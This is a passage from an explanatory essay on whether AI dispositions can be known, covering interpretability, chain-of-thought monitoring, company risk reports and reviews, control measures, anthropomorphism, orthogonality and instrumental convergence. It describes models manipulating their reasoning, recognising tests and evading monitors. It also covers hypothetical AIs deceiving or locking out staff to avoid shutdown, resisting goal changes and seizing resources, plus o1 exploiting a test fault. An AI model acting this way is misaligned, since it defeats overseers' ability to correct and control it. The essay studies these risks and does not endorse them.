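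Another reason for auditors to want the weights is that two models with identical answers can respond differently to further training. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of its answers could distinguish the two versions. But after the same small step of further training, the output of the second version changes about 50 times as much. Companies often keep training a model after they have tested it, so even a complete list of its present answers would not show how it will behave after the next update.

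Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify which parts of a network are responsible for which tasks. The field is more than a decade old and has had some successes. Anthropic, for example, has isolated millions of concepts inside one of its models. But finding a concept is not enough to predict when the model will act on it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reports that experts increasingly dispute the field's value. In September 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki compared the work to neuroscience, because researchers can discover how small mechanisms inside a model operate, but the behaviour of the whole "evades a description we can fully understand".

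### Pachocki's account of the problem

*An Alien Mind* presents AI development as largely an experimental science. OpenAI's researchers try to make testable predictions, but every large training run is an experiment, and the results sometimes surprise them. Results become harder to interpret as models become more capable. Pachocki thinks nobody can assume that a model follows human principles, or extends them to new cases as a human would, because its intelligence comes from a process so unlike the one that produced human intelligence.

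Companies use two main methods to align their models, and he finds a weakness in each. One is to reward good behaviour during training, usually by having another AI grade the model's actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. The other is to build on what the model absorbed from its original training text, for instance by steering it towards the parts of that text in which characters behave well. If developers then train the model hard on extremely difficult tasks, it may learn to rationalise, reinterpreting its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever gets the task done.

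No satisfactory theory of generalization predicts when these methods will hold, so Pachocki considers the ability to check the results arguably even more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main bet has been on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company rewards the model for the outcome and tries not to grade the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to write reasoning that hides a bad intention. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and answers alone.

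Researchers from several rival companies, Pachocki among them, had already described this as a "new and fragile opportunity" in the subtitle of a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025). By September 2026 OpenAI's own evaluations indicated that it could rely on the method less and less. Pachocki gives three reasons:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise much of that activity, which blurs the line between what they grade and what they leave alone.
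2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Models have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning down.

He doesn't think these problems are insurmountable. He hopes that a better understanding of how different training objectives interact will make the reasoning easier to monitor again, and he wants to combine that monitoring with monitors that have direct access to activity inside the network. He also says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

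Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, largely agreed with Pachocki in a reply published the next day, *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. He was more doubtful about the choices companies would make. Pachocki had said that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but prioritizes automating AI research, including alignment research. Mowshowitz agreed that companies can choose which abilities to prioritize, but objected that competition pushes them towards AI that improves itself. If he is right, companies may build the systems that most need a theory of generalization before that theory is found, even if AI helps to find it.

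### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this kind of partial evidence to reach an overall judgement about the company's models. It claims that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is present across many situations and that nobody has noticed. The report gives four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to produce bad results, a review of the current models' training, and a direct assessment of their alignment. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these arguments and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

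Several moderately good arguments can add up to a strong one, provided they don't share a weakness. If two independent tests each miss one bad model in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. But if both miss the same models, because those models recognise when they are being tested, together they still miss one in ten. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report. It accepts that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, pointed out that Anthropic's rating of the overall risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

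METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has examined several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the danger from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Danaher discusses this kind of inference from good behaviour, which is reasonable only if the model could not have been waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm.

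In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

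Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more non-public data when it later reviewed a different section, on the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that these models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

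An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gives no information about what the model would do if it were more capable. The argument may be sound for the models of 2026, but it gets weaker as models improve, and by definition it cannot apply to a superintelligence.

### Control without explanation

The Huxiu article objects to presenting what is unknown now as unknowable in principle. This objection fits Arvan better than Pachocki, because Arvan says that no one can ever extrapolate reliably from safety tests. The article also argues that people may be able to control what they cannot explain.

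That argument has support from within the industry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for safe development, sets out two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals. The second is to restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does in case the training has failed, as a company might with an employee it has reason to distrust. Developers can take these precautions without first establishing whether the model is aligned.

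But a bank's precautions work because no cashier is vastly more capable than everyone who designed them. Shah and colleagues accept that supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable than its supervisor, and they plan to use AI to help. They also assume that general capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps, which would let developers find mistakes in their approach while the models are still manageable. They do not claim that the plan would work for arbitrarily capable systems, and they leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. Control can therefore make up for much of what developers don't know about today's models, but nobody has shown that it could do so for a superintelligence.

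The evidence suggests that how much developers can find out depends on the disposition. A specific hidden aim in a model of roughly present ability may be merely unknown, since three out of four teams found one when they had the weights or the training data to work with. How the most capable models would behave across all the unfamiliar situations that matter is, for now, unknowable in practice. Developers have no theory that predicts this behaviour, their best means of checking it is becoming less reliable, and they plan to build more capable systems before they expect to fix either problem. A superintelligence's dispositions are also unknowable in practice for now, with even less evidence to go on. None of this makes them unknowable in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a goal can't be inferred from behaviour alone, and Arvan argues that a finite set of tests can't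 give certainty. Developers could still have well-founded confidence based on a model's weights, its training history and a theory of generalization, though nobody has yet found such a theory.

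## What do people assume when they picture an AI as human or as alien?

No theory predicts how a superintelligence would behave, so most people imagine being in its place and ask what they would do, as they do every day with other people. Doing this with something that isn't human is anthropomorphism, which means explaining or predicting its behavior by giving it human thoughts, feelings or motives. Other people call the AI an alien, which also brings in assumptions, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance.

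### Using one's own brain as a model

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains why the everyday method of predicting behavior works among people. Nobody understands the brain well enough to calculate what another person will do, but everyone has a brain and can use it to imitate someone else's. To predict how a rival will take an insult, a man can imagine being insulted himself and notice how angry he feels. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference".

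It works only if the two brains share a design. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason to think that human brains do. Suppose a complex organ needs ten genes, and each gene occurs independently in half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 ($2^{10}$) has all ten, so the organ hardly ever works and natural selection has little to act on. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if almost every member gets all of it. People vary in height and temper, but he cites research that found the same basic emotions, with the same facial expressions, in every known culture.

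An AI inherits none of this machinery, yet people apply the method to it even when they know better. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 study in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil questioned people who firmly believed that God could be in several places at once and attend to many events at the same time. But when they retold stories in which God saves somebody from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors on every square centimetre of the Earth. They also pictured Uncomp as humanlike, though to a lesser degree.

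Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed monster sometimes carries off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect would presumably prefer other giant insects. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, he says the artists probably treated the woman's attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, without thinking about the monster's mind. He doubts they reasoned that all minds share human tastes. The title is a term from the physicist E. T. Jaynes for mistaking a fact about one's own mind for a fact about the world.

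Someone shown this mistake may repeat it in another form. The artist could reply that an advanced insect would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer its own tastes to match, but an insect that likes shells has no reason to want to like skin. People make a similar argument when they say that a superintelligence would reason its way to kindness. It could work out what humans call kind, but it would also have to want to be kind already, unless reasoning alone can supply that wish, as some philosophers believe.

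### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a way to think about minds without starting from the human one. In his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", he argued against dividing the world into things that have minds and things that lack them. He wanted researchers from several disciplines to map how minds can resemble one another and differ. Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats each mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many.

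On Yudkowsky's version of the map, all humans fit into a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one that holds all life on Earth. Artificial minds could lie almost anywhere else, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Even if we count only minds that a trillion bits could describe, there are about $2^{10^{12}}$ of them, so a claim about how all of them would behave has that many chances to be false. This problem applies equally to the claim that all superintelligences would be dangerous and the claim that all would be wise.

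Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the space of possible minds "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". This seems right as a rule about assumptions, since nobody can infer from the word "intelligent" that a system gets bored or angry. But the size of the space doesn't show which part of it developers will reach, because they don't choose minds at random. Similarly, almost every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, but books rarely are, because writers choose their letters deliberately. To predict a particular AI, people have to look at how developers made it, and Yudkowsky agrees.

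### Rebels, friends and lawnmowers

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers made in a factory rise up and kill every human but one. They revolt after one of the factory's scientists makes some of them more like people, so even in the play the hostility is a human trait that people added. Isaac Asimov, who complained that robots destroying their creator had become a stock plot, named the fear behind it the Frankenstein complex. The name is a little odd because Mary Shelley's novel contains no AI, as Mind Matters' *AI and the Seductive Optics of the Frankenstein Complex* (2019) notes. Frankenstein stitches his creature together from parts of human bodies.

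Shelley's creature does not start out violent. It asks its maker to do his duty by it, and it turns to violence after he has abandoned it. In *Did He Who Made The Lamb Make Thee?*, Pink-Howitt (2026) reads the whole tradition as a confession by masters, who imagine revolt because they know how they have treated the people beneath them. If that is right, these stories are good evidence about masters but no evidence that a machine would resent anything.

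Films also distort the danger because scriptwriters need an opponent whom the audience can understand and the heroes can fight. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* quotes Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. He says this may be much more probable than human heroes beating back an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

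People in the AI industry also use films like *The Terminator* as shorthand. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that AI development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'", as CBS News reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). But his reasons for resigning concern how AI companies and their researchers behave, not a machine that hates people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that researchers who see the hazards continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

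Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity, but they reject the claim that AIs will take revenge on people who worked them hard without pay. They respond to it in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Vengefulness and a sense of fairness, they argue, depend on particular circuits in the human brain, and a machine can be highly intelligent without them.

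The same reply rebuts the assumption that an AI would be grateful to its makers, or would grow gentler as it grew wiser. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky considers this hopeful mistake an obvious path to catastrophe. Developers who wrongly believe their AI is friendly will switch it on, while developers who know they don't know how to build a friendly one can still decide to wait.

The second half of the web page's title refers to the opposite habit of treating an AI as a "mere machine". In 1989 Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him and that a program would lack intuition and imagination. In his first game against Deep Blue, in 1996, the computer gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, and Kasparov called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had no intuition or love of chess, but it had searched enough positions to calculate the advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares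 find the same habit in the idea of an AI that wipes people out by blindly following an order, like a runaway lawnmower. An AI that was good at predicting the world would know exactly what its owners had meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it might not care.

### The drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear AI are themselves anthropomorphizing it. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal. He attributes history's despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He finds it telling that so few prophets of technology imagine an AI that develops "along female lines",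 able to solve problems but with no wish to rule anyone.

In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that a designed intelligence could as easily be a shmoo as a conqueror. Shmoos are comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people link intelligence with wanting to be in charge because of how humans evolved. Intelligence evolved because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and among our often violent ancestors it also helped them gain rank. The link is looser in other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. In both species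 the males are the ones who fight, over access to females, which suggests to Zador and LeCun that the urge to dominate is tied more to testosterone than to intelligence. An AI has not been through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve even a survival instinct.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun have a good answer to one argument, that humans are the cleverest animals and subdued the rest, so something cleverer will want to subdue humans. The conclusion doesn't follow, because our desire to subdue others came from our ancestry. People who expect an AI to be aggressive merely because it is intelligent have no reply to this.

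A second argument, however, doesn't depend on the AI being aggressive. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's short version, in which an AI that only wants to make paperclips doesn't hate anyone but could use the atoms in human bodies. An AI without a survival instinct could also resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. The claim that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as these is called instrumental convergence. Zador and LeCun discuss HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that attacks its crew to preserve itself, but they consider self-preservation only as an instinct, not as a means of completing a task.

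Pinker calls the paperclip story self-refuting. He says it assumes humans who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rearrange matter but can't understand a request. The second objection works against an AI that misunderstands the request, but not against one that understands it and has other aims. Pinker himself argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so an AI could know what people want without wanting it too. His first objection depends on how much testing can reveal, which for a capable model is less than he supposed.

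The three critics also assume that people decide what an AI is for. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", and Pinker contrasts evolved minds with designed ones. Today's models fit neither description, because they get their dispositions from training. They lack one source of dangerous drives because they didn't evolve by natural selection, but training might supply others. Part of Pinker's case is also out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence and thought it would be commercially dubious, but several companies are now openly trying to build one.

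Another weakness of Pinker's alternatives is that a mind that develops along female lines is still a human mind, and a shmoo is a cartoonist's idea of perfect kindness. They are enough to show that a conqueror isn't inevitable, which is all Pinker needs them for, but they give no more guidance than the conqueror does about what a real AI would want.

### What the word "alien" brings with it

Calling AI an alien may seem safer if picturing it as human is misleading. Stephen Hawking made the comparison in 2014, in a passage Bryan Walsh quotes in Literary Hub's *If Planet Death Doesn't Get Us, an AI Superintelligence Most Certainly Will*. Hawking wrote that if a superior civilization told us it would arrive in a few decades, we would not just reply that we'd leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has suggested reading "AI"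 as "alien intelligence", and Pachocki used the word "alien" in the title of his essay.

Comparing an AI to an alien is a sound way to warn people against inferring its feelings from their own. The comparison lets them take an AI's competence seriously without expecting it to feel as they do. Hawking's use of it is also fair, since he argued only that people should prepare.

"Alien" means "from elsewhere" as well as "unlike us", and an AI comes from here. An alien fleet would arrive whether or not anyone wanted it to, but people can change an AI's design or decline to build it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses the alien comparison himself, points out in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024) that "we get to build the aliens in question". He adds that we can see inside them, because developers can read every artificial neuron, although he wonders what they are seeing.

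Real aliens would presumably have evolved, as humans did. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, notes that they might therefore share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power. It adds that optimists who follow Zador and LeCun think the analogy between aliens and AI fails here, because an AI would not inherit such vices from evolution. In this respect, an extraterrestrial could be more like us than an AI would be. Anyone who pictures an AI as an invader assumes it has the inherited aggression that Zador and LeCun think it would lack.

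An invader also has a purpose before it meets us, and it serves its own side. An AI is less clearly a single agent with lasting interests. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, give each copy different instructions, and replace them all a few months later. The copies might act together, but people who speak of "the aliens" usually assume this without arguing for it. Speaking this way may also arouse a prejudice. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) describes how readily people fear and attack members of other groups, especially formidable ones, and argues that they react the same way to nonhuman minds, including aliens and ghosts.

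The most popular image of an alien AI in the field is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. A drawing that has circulated among AI researchers since the end of 2022 shows it holding up a small smiling mask. The monster stands for the network that has learned from a huge amount of raw text, and the mask for the polite assistant that later training produces. The person who drew it has said that it represents something that thinks in ways humans don't understand, not necessarily something evil. But Lovecraft's shoggoths are artificial slaves that rebelled against their makers, so readers who know the story will recognize the plot of *R.U.R.*

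The mask also suggests a single true face behind it. Carlsmith was drawn to this idea in 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot Sydney was telling people that it wanted to be alive. He sensed some wild energy underneath the personality, then asked whether there was anything underneath at all. A language model can act out many characters, or personas, and perhaps none of them is the real one.

### The man who lived among bears

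Carlsmith's essay is mostly about how to approach a mind that is neither human nor a mere object. He begins with Craig Foster, a filmmaker who dived every day in a kelp forest off South Africa and slowly won the trust of an octopus, until she would ride on his hand. Carlsmith admires this gentleness and would like to see more of it in people's attitude to AI. He also notes that Foster had little to fear, since he was the stronger of the two.

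Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in an Alaskan national park, where he petted them, talked to them and filmed them for hundreds of hours. He refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clear the site thought Treadwell had behaved as if he were among "people wearing bear costumes". Werner Herzog, who made the documentary *Grizzly Man* from the footage, looked for kinship or mercy in the bears' faces and found only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

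Carlsmith thinks Treadwell's mistake was to believe that the bears cared about him, not to care about them, since they really are fellow creatures. Carlsmith also doesn't accept Herzog's blank stare as a picture of AI. Researchers who describe an AI that turns the world into paperclips tend to make it sound like an empty factory, and he objects that an AI could kill people and still be conscious. That would not be a reason to let it win, just as enemy soldiers' fears and anxious mothers are not a reason to let them win.

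His most useful observation is that AIs, unlike bears, will try to seem human. Companies train them to, and an AI may have its own reasons to seem more human than it is. A superintelligence would be charming when it needed to be and might understand people better than they understand themselves. Treadwell had to imagine the warmth in a bear's face, but an AI will actually display warmth, and people will still have to find out whether it has any concern for them. Empathic inference works among humans because warmth and concern go together often enough, so it is risky with an AI, where they may not.

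### In defence of some anthropomorphism

Giving up all talk of what a machine wants or believes would be a mistake too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it wants and what it ought to believe in its situation, and expect it to do whatever best serves those wants.

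A chess player facing a computer does much better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its circuit diagrams. Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to something is legitimate wherever this predicts its behavior well, even for very simple devices. In an extreme example retold in The Open University's teaching material on minds, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said that his thermostat had three beliefs: that it was too hot, too cold, and just right.

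Unlike empathic inference, the intentional stance requires no shared feelings. It would have led to the right forecast for Deep Blue, which wanted to win only in the sense that it reliably chose winning moves. People who argue from subgoals use the same stance, so their argument can't be dismissed as a projection of human emotion. But the stance assumes that the agent reasons well, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that nobody can infer this from behaviour alone. It also requires a starting goal, which is easy to supply for Deep Blue but not for a language model.

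Language models provide a second defence of anthropomorphism, which was hardly available when Yudkowsky mapped the space of possible minds. They learn from human writing, and to predict the next line of an angry letter, a model has to learn a good deal about what angry people write. Someone can therefore predict fairly well how a chatbot will respond to an insult by imagining how a patient shop assistant would respond. Developers have aimed for a kind of mind whose output, at least, looks human.

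For a superintelligence, it matters whether the resemblance goes deeper. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* defines a humanlike AI as one that shares most of the sources of human ability that nobody yet understands explicitly. This definition doesn't depend on whether the AI gets angry or enjoys walking barefoot on a beach. If a model did share those sources, human psychology would be some guide to its behavior even in situations that no human has been in. If it has learned only what people tend to write, human psychology is a good guide in the situations they have written about, but gets worse as further training on hard problems takes the model away from human text. No human has written from experience about being far more intelligent than everyone else on Earth, so the training text on that subject is speculation and fiction, and much of the fiction is about robots that revolt.

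## Would a superintelligence have to hate people to harm them?

Most people who warn about superintelligence think it could harm people without hating them. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but could use the atoms in your body. Similarly, a builder who drains a marsh to put up houses can harm the frogs there without hating them.

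If only hatred could make an AI dangerous, nobody could predict harm without first learning how a very unfamiliar mind feels about people. Yudkowsky's argument tries to avoid this by relying only on claims that would be true for almost any motive:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, and that goal might have nothing to do with human welfare.
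2. Whatever its final goal, it would probably want to keep running and to gain resources, as means to that goal.
3. People use resources that it could use, and they may try to switch it off, so it would come into conflict with them.
4. It would be so much more powerful than people that it would win.

### A chess player that won't be switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro did the early work on these shared means in *The basic AI drives* (2008). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and says it will behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stop people from unplugging it. It will break into other machines and copy itself. It will also try to get more energy, matter and computing time, without caring whom it hurts.

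He calls these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests a felt urge. Most people fill out their tax returns without feeling an urge to, because failing to would cause trouble that interfered with other things they want.

Suppose a laboratory asks a superintelligence to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More processors would give more digits, but processors need electricity and metal, which people want for other purposes. The laboratory also plans to end the project on Friday. The AI might ask for more time, but if the staff refuse, it would get more digits by deceiving them or locking them out than by obeying. Later it might notice that people could build a second AI that would compete for the same electricity. At each step it picks the option that leads to more digits, regardless of what happens to people.

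### Could something so clever have such a stupid goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's level of intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. There are a few exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

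Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might not give up its goal even if it saw that the goal was worthless or wrong. David Hume's view supports this, since he held that a belief alone, even a belief about what is right, can't move anybody to act without a desire. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays.

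Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that "intelligence" has two meanings in the case for danger. *Instrumental* intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goal one has, so it can go with any goal. But to escape human control, an AI would need *general* intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, including asking whether one's goals are worth having.

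Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved Go program. People who fear such a program think it could work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so far beyond the board would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it is too narrow to have that thought, it may also be too narrow to be dangerous, like existing programs, which play Go better than any human without threatening anyone.

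The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could have the thought without acting on it, because the only standard it has for judging its goal is the goal itself. If an AI whose goal is to maximize paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will nearly always keep the old one. It might change its goal if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but it would do so to protect the paperclips.

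Häggström admits that this argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal. He says three things would have to be true for him to be wrong: objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three, and even if they were true, people might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximize pleasure, a superintelligence might replace human brains with matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

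Häggström's reply seems right but incomplete. People usually revise one goal in light of their others, and an AI with many goals could do the same. A language model trained on human writing may well end up with many goals, so Müller and Cannon's point about humans is somewhat relevant to what kinds of AI to expect.

Bostrom's thesis concerns only which AIs are possible, not which to expect. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for treating the claim that a brilliant mind could have a terrible goal as if it meant that such a mind probably will. The criticism is fair when they do this. The thesis shows that we can't rely on intelligence to make an AI good, without showing that the AI will be bad.

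### What random goals would make likely

Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents will probably try to survive, keep their present goals, think better, improve their technology and gain more resources, because doing so would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him reach his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. To find out what would be worth pursuing, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia and supposes that her desires are a random draw. Every possible way the world could go gets a score for how much she wants it, subject to three conditions:

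- *Equal averages:* no outcome has a higher expected score than any other.
- *Symmetry:* a score is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.
- *Independence:* the score of one outcome gives no information about the score of another.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score. Gallow proves that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, she is equally likely to prefer either one to the other. If her options are to seize the power grid or leave it alone, she is as likely to seize it as not.

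When Sia has more options, or faces a series of decisions, he finds three biases. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance (here he also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve). She is more likely to choose acts that give her more options later. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them.

A game with prizes illustrates the preference for further choices. Suppose Sia is offered 100 equally promising prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The chance that she likes the first prize best is only one in 100, so she will almost certainly wait. The choice between keeping and changing her desires is similar. If she keeps them, she can later pick whichever of two outcomes she prefers, but if she changes them, her new self will pick one particular outcome. Two of the three possible results require keeping her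 desires, so if all three are equally promising, the chance that she keeps them is two in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. A bias towards having more choices can favour risking death. If playing safe ends the game but surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, that bias makes Sia more likely to pull the trigger. An act can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom pick either. He concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

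The proofs are sound, but the independence condition limits what they show about real AIs. Under that condition, knowing Sia's opinion of a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict her opinion of a world with a million and one. An AI with a goal that people can describe, such as making paperclips or curing cancer, would rank similar worlds similarly. Gallow has told critics that he chose the most natural way to spread the probabilities, and asked which one they would use instead. That is a reasonable question for anyone who talks about "almost any goal", but someone worried about AI can avoid it by talking only about the goals that training might produce.

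An article in Skeptic magazine makes this narrower argument, that AIs with open-ended goals would seek resources because resources are scarce and help with almost everything. Gallow's counterexample is a Sia who only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and who would lose time by hoarding anything. The article's own example is an AI that only has to put one strawberry on a plate, but might still seize the world's computers to check repeatedly that the strawberry is there. The two cases differ because extra effort would delay the milk, whereas extra checking could make the AI slightly more certain about the strawberry. Harmful behaviour therefore depends on details of the goal that may look trivial to the people who set it.

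Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, expects companies to build AIs that never reduce their effort, because those are the ones that solve hard problems and earn money. He cites a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and steal secret text. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test, but o1 found another fault, started the program itself and had it print the text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but an AI can persist at a task without having an open-ended goal, and it may stop once the task is done.

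Gallow partly confirms Bostrom's claim that AIs would protect their goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals, because it no longer has that one. They may be right about what rationality requires, but an AI that chooses its actions by predicting how many paperclips will result would still resist a change of goal if it foresaw that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

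### Gorillas and the gap in power

Conflicting goals don't always end in disaster. Two countries may both want more land and still trade with each other, because each would lose more in a war than it could gain. This deterrent weakens as one side gets stronger.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise, by accident, to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Loggers, miners and farmers have destroyed much of the gorillas' forest without hating the animals.

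MIRI expects superintelligence to surpass humans in economic, scientific and military ability. It notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that adding computing power to an AI is much easier than evolving a larger brain.

The comparison leaves out that people gained power over gorillas through numbers, tools and knowledge built up over generations, not through intelligence alone. One unarmed person in a forest full of gorillas would not be in charge. A new superintelligence would start with the knowledge, but it would depend on people to run power stations and make computer chips. If it killed them before machines could do their jobs, it would soon stop working. Companies are already trying to build such machines for their own reasons.

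Gorillas still exist partly because some people like them and pay for rangers and reserves. Most people rarely think about gorillas, but a little concern from a few people has made a large difference.

### Would slight kindness be enough?

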